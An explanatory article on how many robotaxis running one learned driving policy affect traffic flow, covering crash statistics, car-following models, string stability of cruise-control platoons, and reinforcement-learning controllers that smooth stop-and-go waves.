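# How many copies of one learned driving policy change traffic for everyone

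## What changes when one driving policy controls many cars

A driving policy is the rule that turns what a car observes into driving decisions, such as how hard to brake, when to change lanes, and which gap in oncoming traffic to take. Every human driver has a slightly different one. In an automated car, the policy is usually a trained neural network, and an operator can install the same network in thousands of vehicles. The cars that run one policy, usually under one operator, make up a fleet. The fleet's penetration rate is the share of vehicles on a road that run the policy. Traffic researchers use the term "mixed autonomy" for roads that automated and human-driven vehicles share.

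Developers mostly judge a policy one car at a time, by whether the car avoids crashes, reaches its destination and gives its passengers a tolerable ride. Traffic engineers ask how many vehicles get through a road in an hour and how long everybody waits. A policy that does well by the developers' standard can still slow the road down, or speed it up, once enough cars run it, and tests of a single car do not show which will happen.

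### How operators train a policy and copy it

Engineers train driving policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record human drivers and adjust the network's weights (its internal numbers) until it responds to the same sensor readings roughly as the humans did. The network then drives passably in ordinary situations but learns little about situations the recorded drivers seldom met. In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator, receives numerical rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones, and adjusts its weights to favour behaviour that earned more reward. The designer chooses the reward, and if it covers only the car's own safety, progress and comfort, nothing in the training discourages the car from delaying those behind it.

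Companies combine the two. The Chinese operator Pony.ai says in a stock-exchange filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that pre-training builds basic driving skill and reinforcement learning in simulation then takes the policy beyond what human driving data contain. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company then distils them, training smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. The policy also practises in virtual worlds, for billions of miles according to Waymo (2026). A second onboard system, which Waymo (2026) calls an independent validation layer, monitors every trajectory the driving model proposes. This software is also shared across cars, and each copy works from inside one car.

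Once the network is ready, another copy costs almost nothing, so the size of a fleet depends on how many cars the operator can buy and support. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by year end. Its rival WeRide had passed 1,800 by the end of July (虎嗅网 2026, *小马智行*). Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter (杨 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

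These numbers are still small compared with the traffic of a large city. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown that puts more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Spread evenly over the areas Waymo serves, that comes to roughly four cars per square mile in San Francisco and seven or eight in Los Angeles. But robotaxis go where the riders are, so the penetration rate varies by road and by hour, and outside a concert hall at closing time it can be many times the city's average.

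### What a crash comparison establishes

The best evidence about single cars is Waymo's comparison of its own crash record with that of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in five metropolitan areas. Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo's rate was 0.01, 95% lower than the human rate of 0.21.

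Waymo's benchmark for human drivers comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate, and covers only surface streets. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The method cannot adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night.

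Outside checks have mostly produced similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent American body, analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers, although the robotaxis had a higher rate in Austin (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its past record may not reflect its current technology. Still, in the traffic conditions so far, a Waymo car gets into far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver.

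The size of the gap depends on the kind of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. Front-to-rear crashes, where one car runs into the back of another, fell by 48%, the smallest reduction among the crash types that Waymo lists. These crashes involve one driver reacting to another car's braking. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they do not show how often the robotaxi was the car in front.

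The comparison measures little of a car's effect on the traffic around it. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its own car, which keeps the comparison fair because police records treat human-driven cars the same way. But if a robotaxi brakes abruptly and stops safely, and two cars further back collide with each other, Waymo does not count that crash. The comparison also leaves out delay. In early March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and such events rarely appear in the data that companies must report to the federal government, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). In November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were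 holding back traffic. Waymo told Sataua that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, which means they would not add to its crash rate.

Waymo discusses scale once in its notes on method, where it points out that a rate of injured people per mile would appear to fall as a fleet grew, even if each car crashed as often as before. More of the vehicles in any one crash would belong to the fleet, and the same injuries would be divided by more fleet miles. Partly for that reason, the company counts crashed vehicles per mile instead. That measure is sensible for a safety comparison because fleet size does not distort it, but measuring how fleet size affects traffic on a road requires other quantities.

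### Flow, density and speed

Traffic engineers describe a stream of cars by three of them. Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a fixed point in an hour. Density is the number of vehicles on a kilometre of road at one moment. Speed is the average speed of those vehicles. The three obey a simple identity:

flow = density × speed

If a motorway lane has 20 cars per kilometre, all travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, its flow is 20 × 90 = 1,800 cars an hour, or one car every two seconds. The time between one car and the next passing the same point is called the time headway. If every car instead keeps a headway of 2.5 seconds at the same speed, density falls to 16 cars per kilometre and the lane carries 16 × 90 = 1,440 cars an hour. The lane loses a fifth of its flow because each car leaves a slightly more cautious gap, which a test of that car alone would probably reward.

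### Simulating traffic one car at a time

No one can fill a city with cars running an untested policy, so much of the research relies on traffic microsimulation, which represents every vehicle separately. At each step, typically a fraction of a second, the program determines what each simulated driver can observe, computes each driver's acceleration, and moves all the cars forward. Queues and waves of braking emerge from these individual reactions without being programmed in.

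The rule that supplies the accelerations along a lane is a car-following model. The most widely used is the Intelligent Driver Model, which dates from 2000 and which Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, review. Its core is one line:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, a the maximum acceleration and s the actual gap to the car ahead. The exponent δ sets how gently the car eases off as it nears v₀. The desired gap d is

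d = s₀ + T × v + v × Δv / (2√(a × b))

where s₀ is the gap the driver keeps at a standstill, T the preferred time headway, Δv the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, and b a comfortable rate of braking. (The model does not let the last two terms together fall below zero.) On an empty road only the first part of the formula matters, and the car speeds up to v₀. Behind a slower car the desired gap swells, the last term takes over and the car brakes.

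For example, a car might be travelling at 25 metres per second, 60 metres behind another that is 5 metres per second slower. With the typical values s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1 and b = 1.5 metres per second squared, v₀ = 120 kilometres an hour and δ = 4, its desired gap is about 90 metres. The actual gap is only two thirds of that, so the car brakes moderately, at 1.6 metres per second squared.

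To study mixed autonomy, researchers use this formula to drive most of the simulated cars and the policy under test to drive the rest, then vary the proportion. The formula's simplifications affect the results. In its basic form it is deterministic, whereas people are erratic and differ from one another. It also avoids collisions by construction, so Zhou and colleagues judge it unsuitable for evaluating safety. It is much better suited to studying delay.

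### One car's score and everybody's delay

With these tools it is possible to put the difference between the two kinds of test exactly. Write π for a policy. A single-vehicle evaluation estimates

S(π) = the expected score of one car that runs π, in traffic that stays fixed.

"Fixed" means that the other road users are whoever happens to be there, nearly all of them human, and that their behaviour does not depend on how many other cars run π. A fleet-level evaluation estimates

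D(π, p) = the total delay to all road users when a share p of the vehicles run π.

Delay here is each trip's actual travel time minus the time it would take on an empty road, summed over all trips, including those by human drivers. S is one number for each policy, whereas D is a curve over p. *Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this difference. A driving record from roads where p is close to zero, however long, describes only the left-hand end of the curve. The rest of the curve cannot be inferred from S, for three reasons.

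Small delays to others add up. The following example uses invented figures and exact arithmetic. In the lane described above, human drivers keep a headway of 2 seconds and the policy keeps 2.5. Cars arrive at a rate of 1,700 an hour for one hour, and then no more arrive. We assume that each car's headway does not depend on what it is following.

| Share running the policy | Cars the lane can carry per hour | Longest wait | Total delay |
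|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800 | none | none |
| 10% | 1,756 | none | none |
| 50% | 1,600 | about 4 minutes | 53 vehicle-hours |
| 100% | 1,440 | about 11 minutes | 153 vehicle-hours |

The policy causes no delay until it controls about 24% of cars. Beyond that share a queue forms, and every additional copy lengthens it. A pilot project with a few dozen cars would correctly find no delay, but that result would not hold above the 24% share. By the same calculation, a policy that kept shorter gaps than people do would improve traffic flow.

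Copies also respond to one another. A policy that learned to drive among humans has learned to react to how humans brake, hesitate and leave gaps. As p rises, the car in front is more often another copy, so the policy increasingly reacts to its own behavior. If each car in a line of copies slows slightly more than the one ahead, a small slowdown can grow until traffic stops far behind the first car to brake. Engineers call a line string stable if the disturbance shrinks as it travels back. A test with one automated car among human drivers doesn't check for this, because it has no line of copies.

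Cars that share a driving policy can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling on any given day. If the stalls are independent, as breakdowns of privately owned cars mostly are, about one car stalls a day, and ten would stall on the same day less than once in 20,000 years. If all the stalls have one common cause, all 1,000 cars stall at once, about every three years on average. The rate per car is the same in both cases, so no single-vehicle statistic can distinguish them. A tow truck can handle one stalled car a day, but 1,000 at once would close streets, as the robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan did on a smaller scale.

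### Policy, routing and servers

A fleet's "software" covers at least three layers, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others. The driving policy runs in the car and controls gaps, braking and lane changes over seconds and tens of metres. The routing system picks the streets for a trip, which affects traffic over minutes and across a whole district. The fleet's servers and staff support both layers by dispatching cars, distributing maps and updates, and helping vehicles that get stuck. Reimer told Sataua that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes."

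Each layer can harm traffic while the other two work properly. A policy that brakes too sharply will disturb motorway traffic however the cars were routed. Forty cars that drive well will still jam a side street if the routing system sends them all down it in the same five minutes. A lost connection or an overloaded support desk can leave cars stranded that were driving well a minute earlier. The remedies also differ, since retraining the policy won't relieve an overloaded support desk and a better route planner won't change the gap between two cars on a motorway.

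## How a small slowdown grows along a line of identical cars

In a string-stable line of cars, a small slowdown shrinks as it passes from car to car, but in an unstable line it grows, and a driver half a kilometre behind may have to stop for no visible reason. Traffic engineers call the resulting band of slow traffic, which moves backwards along the line, a stop-and-go wave.

A single car is usually required to have local stability, which means that behind a steady leader it returns to its proper gap after a small disturbance. This is a weaker condition than string stability. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, compare the two for a simple controller that moves the car's speed towards a target set by the gap. Any positive settings make the controller locally stable, but it is string stable only if the desired time gap is also at least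 twice the time the car takes to adjust its speed. A car can therefore follow its leader well in a test and still amplify a small slowdown when twenty copies of it drive in a row.

### Why a follower slows more than its leader

Most of the evidence concerns adaptive cruise control, a feature of ordinary cars that measures the distance and speed of the car ahead, usually by radar, and works the accelerator and brakes. It is far simpler than the policy of a driverless car, which makes the mechanism easier to see. Researchers often describe it with one line:

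acceleration = k1 × (gap − η − t_h × speed) + k2 × (leader's speed − own speed)

Here η is the gap the controller leaves at a standstill and t_h is its time gap in seconds, so it aims for a gap of η + t_h × speed. The first term corrects errors in the gap, and the second matches the car's speed to the leader's. The numbers k1 and k2 set how strongly the car makes each correction.

Suppose that t_h is 1.5 seconds and the leader permanently slows by 1 metre per second. The follower now needs a gap 1.5 metres shorter, and it closes in on the leader while it is still the faster car. If it responds briskly, it closes in by no more than 1.5 metres before the speeds match, and it never has to go slower than the leader. If it responds sluggishly, it gets too close and must drop below the leader's speed for a while to reopen the gap, so the third car has to respond to a larger drop in speed than the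 second car did.

A longer time gap helps because the follower can lose more distance before it is too close. A larger k2 also helps because the car starts to slow as soon as the speeds differ, before it has lost much of the gap.

### The gain from one car to the next

Suppose the leader's speed oscillates slightly around its average at a frequency ω, so that one full cycle takes 2π/ω seconds. The follower's speed then oscillates at the same frequency but with a different amplitude. The gain is the ratio of the follower's amplitude to the leader's.

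Write w for the leader's deviation from the average speed and u for the follower's. The gap changes at the rate w − u, so differentiating the model once with respect to time removes the gap, and η with it:

u″ + (k2 + k1 × t_h) × u′ + k1 × u = k2 × w′ + k1 × w

For a regular swing, each differentiation amounts to multiplying by iω, where i is the square root of −1. Solving for the ratio of u to w and taking its size gives

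gain² = (k1² + k2² × ω²) / [(k1 − ω²)² + (k2 + k1 × t_h)² × ω²]

The disturbance shrinks if the gain is below 1. Most of the terms cancel when we set the top of the fraction against the bottom, and the gain is at most 1 exactly when

ω² ≥ k1 × (2 − k1 × t_h² − 2 × k2 × t_h)

Quick swings, with a large ω, pass this test easily and slow ones are the hardest. For the line to damp swings of every frequency, the right-hand side must be zero or less, which means

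k1 × t_h² + 2 × k2 × t_h ≥ 2

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, give an example of an unstable controller with k1 = 0.2, k2 = 0.2 and t_h = 1.5 seconds. The left-hand side is 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, well below the 2 needed for string stability. A car with this controller amplifies every swing that takes longer than about 14 seconds, and the gain peaks at about 1.12 for a swing of about 21 seconds.

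At the worst frequency, each car's speed swings 12% more than that of the car ahead, so the swings compound along the line. If the first car's speed swings by 1 metre per second, the seventh car behind it swings by about 2.2 metres per second, and the twentieth by about 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres an hour.

Lengthening this controller's time gap to about 2.3 seconds satisfies the condition but reduces the lane's flow. With cars 5 metres long, η = 10 metres and a speed of 25 metres per second, the flow falls from about 1,710 to about 1,230 cars an hour. Raising k2 to about 0.52 instead also satisfies the condition, without taking up more road. Each car then copies its leader's changes of speed more promptly, which its passengers may find less comfortable.

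The formula is an approximation for small disturbances. It has no limits on braking or speed, whereas a real wave stops growing once cars are at a standstill. A single dip in speed also grows less than a repeated swing at the worst frequency, because a dip mixes slow and quick components and the quick ones fade. The formula also assumes that cars react instantly, but real cars react with a delay, which makes disturbances grow more.

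### Cruise control on the test track

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. A lead car switched between set speeds while the test car followed on cruise control, first at its closest gap setting and then at its farthest. The team used satellite positions of both cars to fit five parameters for each model and setting: k1, k2, t_h, η and a delay in sensing the leader. All seven models were string unstable at both settings.

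The cars missed the stability condition by a wide margin. Without the delay, the fitted values put the left-hand side of the condition between 0.30 and 0.89, while stability requires 2. The fitted k2 never exceeded 0.34, so these cars respond only weakly to a difference in speed.

The team then tested the result with real cars. A computer-controlled research vehicle led seven identical full-size sedans, all at the closest following setting, at 50 miles an hour, then braked to 44. Each sedan braked harder than the one in front. The last had slowed by 25 miles an hour when it fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and left the driver in control. Over seven cars, the slowdown had grown from 6 miles an hour to 25, an average increase of about 23% per car.

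The delay accounts for much of this growth. With the sedan's fitted values, including the 0.95-second delay raises the peak gain from about 1.13 to about 1.28 per car.

A simulation built from the two-car tests had predicted a final dip of 21 miles an hour, slightly less than the real line produced. So testers can detect this problem with two cars if they vary the leader's speed and compare how much each car's speed changes. The ordinary scores for safety, progress and comfort do not include that comparison.

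In further simulations, unstable cars differed widely. At its closest gap setting, a mid-size SUV lost its cruise control in any line of more than four vehicles, while a hybrid hatchback kept its cruise control in lines of up to 15. In nearly all the models, the disturbance grew more slowly at the farthest gap setting.

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found the same instability in a 2015 luxury electric car and cite tests from 2003 and 2014 with similar results. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) analyses two European test campaigns from 2019, one with five cars on a Swedish proving ground and one with ten on a Hungarian one. The cruise-control lines were string unstable in both, again with lower gains at the longest gap setting. Korbmacher and colleagues report that the cars in Sweden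 took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds to react. They also describe a Dutch-led trial in which seven cars with cruise control and lane centring covered almost 500 kilometres of public road. Lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked collisions.

These results contradict earlier simulations. A 2001 study found that certain cruise controllers could remove almost all congestion if a fifth of cars used them, and a 2004 study found that the same share could suppress traffic jams. Such studies had to assume how the controllers behave because manufacturers do not publish their designs. Many of the assumed controllers were string stable and had no delay. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that the commercial systems are unstable because manufacturers prioritize the comfort of the car's own occupants, which makes the systems respond slowly.

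That explanation also applies to learned policies, because a reward based only on passenger comfort will favour the same gentle, late response. A few groups have trained controllers to damp waves instead. The track tests of commercial systems that Korbmacher and colleagues review were all published by 2021, so they are weak evidence about the newest cars on sale, and they do not cover driverless cars.

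Radio links between cars can also keep a slowdown from growing. In cooperative cruise control, each car broadcasts its speed and acceleration, so a follower can react before its own radar detects a change. In a 2014 experiment, a line of four cars amplified disturbances on ordinary cruise control and damped them when the cars communicated. Other tests of communicating cars cut the time gap to 0.6 seconds, about half the shortest gap typical of ordinary systems. A single operator that controlled every car in a line could in principle use such messages without waiting for an industry standard, but they would not help a robotaxi that follows an ordinary car.

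### What recordings of automated cars suggest

The closest thing to a measurement of driverless cars comes from recordings that companies have released for research. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) combined data from Waymo, Lyft and the Argoverse 2 collection with recordings of commercial cruise control and human drivers. They cut the recordings into more than 10 million four-second pieces and fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each. They then used the fitted models to generate lines of 100 cars and calculated how much a disturbance would grow from the first car to the last.

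The growth depended heavily on speed. In the worst mixes of vehicles, the 5% of lines with the most growth amplified a disturbance by a factor of about 3.5 or more at 10 metres per second. That threshold was about 1.4 at 20 metres per second and below 1.05 at 30. A factor of 3.5 over 99 followers is only about 1.3% growth per car, compounded along the line, compared with 23% per car in Gunter's line of sedans.

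Slowdowns grew most where automated cars were numerous and drove in clusters, and alternating them with human-driven cars partly interrupted this growth. A fleet that sends many cars to the same place at the same time would tend to create such clusters.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Lyu and colleagues pooled driverless prototypes with cruise-control cars, so their figures do not describe Waymo or any other single policy. Each swing of the disturbances that grow in their lines takes about a minute or longer, but each piece of data lasts four seconds, so the result depends on whether the Intelligent Driver Model extends correctly from seconds to minutes. At 10 metres per second, human followers also amplified disturbances. Recordings at different speeds often come from different kinds of road, so some of the apparent effect of speed may be due to the kind of road.

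At low speed, where amplification was strongest, the automated cars already kept longer time gaps than people did. Lyu and colleagues therefore argue that developers should improve how the car responds to changes in the speed of the car ahead, since lengthening the gap further would reduce road capacity and might not remove the amplification. Both the recordings and the formula support this conclusion.

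### Human drivers make waves too

In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a circular track. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, the cars began in a uniform flow, but small fluctuations in driving grew into a traffic jam even though the track had no bottleneck. Many of the same researchers reported similar results from another circuit experiment in 2013. A circle suits this kind of experiment because the last car's braking reaches the first car and goes round again, so a disturbance never leaves the track.

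Longer lines on straight roads behave similarly. In January 2013 a Chinese team put 25 drivers in a line on a 3.2-kilometre stretch of suburban road in Hefei. The leader held a constant speed, and the others drove as they normally would but without overtaking. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) found in *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* that a car's speed varied more the further back it was. When the leader drove at about 15 to 50 kilometres an hour, the rear cars' speeds fluctuated by more than 20 kilometres an hour in typical runs. When the leader drove at speeds near 15 kilometres an hour, some of the rear cars stopped.

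In the standard models, the variation starts small and then accelerates along the line. The team was surprised to find that in Hefei it rose steadily when the leader was slow, and at higher speeds rose quickly over the first cars and then levelled off. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) found the same levelling-off in American car-following experiments. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the Hefei curve closely with one change to the Intelligent Driver Model, which let each driver's preferred headway jump at random between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds. In that account, much of the disturbance comes from the drivers' inconsistency, since a driver who suddenly wants a longer gap has to slow down to get it.

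In *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency*, however, 87.5% of the estimates for manual driving were string stable, while the cruise-control lines were not. This may be compatible with the Hefei experiment. A driver can pass on only part of the leader's disturbance and still add a new one, and because the Hefei leader drove at a nearly steady speed, that experiment shows mainly what the drivers added.

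### Does variety among drivers stabilise traffic?

In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (June 2026), Zhou, Jin and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion. They argue that lines of human-driven cars damp disturbances because people vary, while lines of automated cars amplify them because the cars all respond alike. If they are right, copying one policy into thousands of cars would be dangerous however good the policy was.

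Their main exhibit sets a run of 25 human drivers beside a simulation. In the human run, small fluctuations stayed small and no wave formed. For the automated side, the team kept the leader's recorded movements and replaced the 24 followers with identical copies of a cruise-control model, using settings that Gunter's group had fitted to real cars. Six bands of slow traffic formed and travelled backwards. The team repeated the comparison for four kinds of run:

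| Run | Speed variation, human | Speed variation, simulated | Time almost stopped, human | Time almost stopped, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5.9 km/h | 31.4 km/h | 0.3% | 35.5% |
| Mild disturbance | 11.6 km/h | 35.1 km/h | 8.6% | 40.5% |
| Strong disturbance | 26.8 km/h | 47.3 km/h | 15.2% | 36.0% |
| Repeated stop-and-go | 7.2 km/h | 18.5 km/h | 10.2% | 43.8% |

Average speeds were almost equal within each pair, but the simulated cars used 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel.

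Zhou and colleagues then look for the cause in how people choose their gaps. They had 11 drivers follow the same sequence of speed changes in 109 runs. The drivers' gaps varied widely at any given speed, and above about 24 kilometres an hour the largest gaps grew disproportionately. They suggest that this flexible spacing damps disturbances, because a large gap can absorb a leader's braking before the follower has to respond. Cruise control lacks this flexibility because its gap grows almost in proportion to speed.

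The human line comes from the Hefei experiment in which Jiang, also an author of the new paper, had reported growing disturbances 12 years earlier. *Experimental features of emissions and fuel consumption in a car-following platoon* (2023) reports 35 runs in that experiment, and the picture of a calm human line shows one of them. The table also includes human runs with strong waves. In the run with the strong disturbance, people spent 15% of the time almost at a standstill, and the new paper describes its four human runs as ranging from smooth driving to strongly amplified oscillation. The data therefore support the claim that these drivers did better than this simulated controller, but not the general claim that human lines damp disturbances.

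The automated line was only simulated. Even in the "stable" run, the cars' typical acceleration or braking was 6.2 metres per second squared, about as hard as an emergency stop and twice the simulation's limit on the controller's own commands. The paper attributes the excess to hard braking in the waves. Real drivers would have taken over long before that, as the last driver in Gunter's test did after seven cars.

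The comparison also fails to isolate the effect of uniformity. The human line was varied and the simulated one uniform, but the simulated controller was also unstable. Its gain exceeded 1, so a line of such cars would have produced waves for that reason alone. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to test identical cars with a stable controller, or varied cars with unstable ones. The team does say that its result concerns one kind of rule-based controller and that learned systems may act differently.

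A simpler possible explanation for the difference is that human drivers respond more strongly than automated cars to the leader's speed. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, fitted a similar model to human drivers on a ring road and to cruise-control cars in traffic. The parameter corresponding to k2 was above 1 for most of the people and below 1 for most of the automated cars. When k2 is above 1 and the time gap is more than a second, the stability condition holds for any k1. Human delay and inconsistency reduce that advantage, which is presumably why people still make waves. But a stronger response to the leader's speed would calm a line even if all its drivers were identical. Zhao and Yu also found that two cars of the same kind can differ by more than the average human driver differs from the average automated car, which makes it hard to treat one group as varied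 and the other as uniform.

Theory allows a direct check on variety. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives the stability condition for a line in which every car is different. Rewritten for the model in this section, each car contributes a margin of

(k1 × t_h² + 2 × k2 × t_h − 2) / (2 × k1)

and the line damps slow disturbances if the margins add up to more than zero. When all the cars are the same, this reduces to the earlier condition.

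Differences between cars can raise or lower the sum of their margins, making a line more or less stable. If every car has k1 = k2 = 0.2 and a time gap of 2.25 seconds, each margin is −0.22 and the line is slightly unstable. If half the cars instead keep 1.5 seconds and half keep 3 seconds, the average gap is unchanged, but the margins become −2.4 and +2.5 and the line is stable. In another line, every car has k1 = 0.2, k2 = 0.35 and a time gap of 2 seconds, so each margin is +0.5 and the line is stable. If half of these cars instead have k1 = 0.05 and half have k1 = 0.35, the average k1 is unchanged, but the margins become −4.0 and +1.1 and the line amplifies disturbances.

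*L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (2016) describes simulations of two mixed lines, each with 30 following cars whose settings were drawn at random. One line damped a disturbance even though eight of its cars were unstable, and the other amplified it even though nine of its cars were stable.

Identical cars can also damp waves, depending on their controller. In the paper on the electric car, Gunter and colleagues simulated nine copies of one controller with k1 = k2 = 0.5. When the leader slowed, the line overshot badly at a time gap of 0.75 seconds, but at 3.2 seconds every car responded more smoothly than the one in front. Developers can also train a neural network to damp waves. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) adds a string-stability requirement to the training of a learned car-following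 model. In a simulation that followed a disturbance through 99 identical cars, the model was string stable at every steady speed.

In mixed traffic, a car that amplifies disturbances may have one behind it that damps them. Identical cars can't compensate for each other in this way because they all have the same gain, and 20 of them multiply a disturbance by that gain raised to the twentieth power. At the frequency of the disturbance, a gain of 1.05 per car makes it about 2.7 times larger by the twentieth car, while a gain of 0.95 cuts it to about a third. In a test with one car following one leader, the same gains would make the follower slow by only 5% more or 5% less than its leader.

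## Learned policies trained to smooth stop-and-go traffic

A car with a gain below 1 smooths the traffic behind it. Researchers have built cars to do this, first with hand-written rules and then with neural networks.

### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated Sugiyama's circular-track experiment but let a computer take over the accelerator and brakes of one car. They put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres round. They told the other drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. Waves appeared in every run. The team let them persist for at least 45 seconds, then switched on the computer control, and the waves died away.

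The controlled car did little more than drive at the average speed of the traffic. In a stop-and-go wave, a car that holds the average speed travels as far as the car ahead in the same time, but the gap between them grows when the car ahead speeds up and shrinks when it stops. One controller, called FollowerStopper, held a speed chosen by an observer outside the ring and slowed down only when the gap became too short. Another estimated the average from the car's own recent speeds. In one experiment, a trained human held the chosen speed and this also worked, so the benefit came from the style of driving and did not require a computer.

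Fuel consumption fell by up to 40% and the number of cars passing a point rose by up to 15%, compared with the same traffic when waves were present. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that the variance of the cars' speeds fell by 50% to 80% with FollowerStopper.

One car in 22 can smooth the traffic because the drivers' effects on a swing in speed multiply as it passes from car to car. If each of 21 human drivers enlarged a swing by 5%, it would end up about 2.8 times larger, and the controlled car would have to pass on no more than about 36% of it to stop the wave from growing on each lap. The ring makes this easier because the controlled car meets the same wave repeatedly. On a motorway it meets a wave once, and the wave then travels on through many more drivers. The ring also had no second lane from which other cars could cut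 into the gap ahead of the controlled car.

### Learning to smooth waves in simulation

FollowerStopper must be given the right speed, which keeps changing on a real road. Reinforcement learning offered a way round this. Flow, an open-source framework released in 2017, connects learning algorithms to traffic microsimulators such as SUMO, so that a neural network can be trained to drive among simulated humans. In the ring-road experiments that Jang and colleagues summarise, hand-designed controllers worked very well in the conditions they were designed for but poorly in others. Simple networks trained in Flow stabilised traffic over a range of densities, including some that were not used in training.

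Members of the same group then simulated part of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles. They created waves by imposing a speed limit of 5 metres per second at the far end of the road, and let the learned policy drive 10% of the cars. Each of these cars observed only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The policy used these to set the car's acceleration, and it earned more reward when energy consumption was lower. Average fuel consumption across all vehicles, including human-driven ones, fell by 25%, and the road carried as many cars as before. When the researchers changed the speed limit, the policy performed about as well as versions of FollowerStopper set to the new limit, although the policy was not given the limit.

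These savings depend on the simulated waves, which Vinitsky (2022) calls "very unrealistic" in *From sim-to-real*. The group therefore built a simpler simulator around recordings of real traffic.

### Training behind a recorded driver

The recordings came from Interstate 24 near Nashville, where the researchers planned to test their controllers. They drove an instrumented car along a 14.5-kilometre section and logged its speed, acceleration and gap to the car ahead. In the simulator, a lead car replays one of these recordings in a single lane. The car with the learned policy drives behind it, followed by 24 cars that use the Intelligent Driver Model to simulate human drivers. The team chose the model's settings so that these cars amplify stop-and-go waves at low speed, as human drivers do.

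In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe training one version, which they tested only in simulation. They chose four recordings that contained stop-and-go waves, because free-flowing traffic would have left nothing to smooth, and trained the policy on 50-second pieces of them. Its inputs were the speeds of its own car and the car in front, the gap between them, and some delayed information about traffic up to a kilometre ahead. Training took about six hours on 90 processors.

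In training, a single copy of the policy always followed a recorded human driver. The researchers later added more copies in longer simulated lines of cars. In one line of 200 cars, a copy led each group of 20. The recorded car at the front came to a stop, but the copies behind it kept moving, and each slowed down less than the one ahead. They opened larger gaps than the simulated humans kept, and these gaps absorbed the braking ahead. The gaps shrank from one copy to the next because less of the braking wave was left to absorb. Fuel efficiency over all 200 cars improved by 12.7%.

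Lichtlé and colleagues measured how the savings varied with traffic and the number of copies, using six recordings they had kept out of training. With the policy in 4% of cars, miles per gallon over the whole line rose by 4% on a recording of mostly free-flowing traffic and by 20% on the one with the strongest waves. With the policy in 10% of cars, the improvements were 7% and 29%. On the recording with the strongest waves, 2.5 times as many copies therefore produced less than 1.5 times the improvement.

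When the simulator allowed other cars to change lanes, some moved into the larger gaps, and the 20% improvement fell to 15%. In that run, the road carried 5% fewer cars than with human drivers alone. Lichtlé and colleagues found that raising the limit on the gap usually saved more fuel but reduced throughput further. A fleet trained this way could therefore cut fuel use but add to delay on a road already near capacity.

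Human drivers help to make the waves, so imitating them would not have taught the policy to behave like this. The project did train a network to imitate a hand-designed controller that used live information about traffic further down the road. The network learned to approximate the controller's behaviour from what a single car can sense. Over ten simulated scenarios, the controller saved 16.6% of energy on average and the network saved 14.5%.

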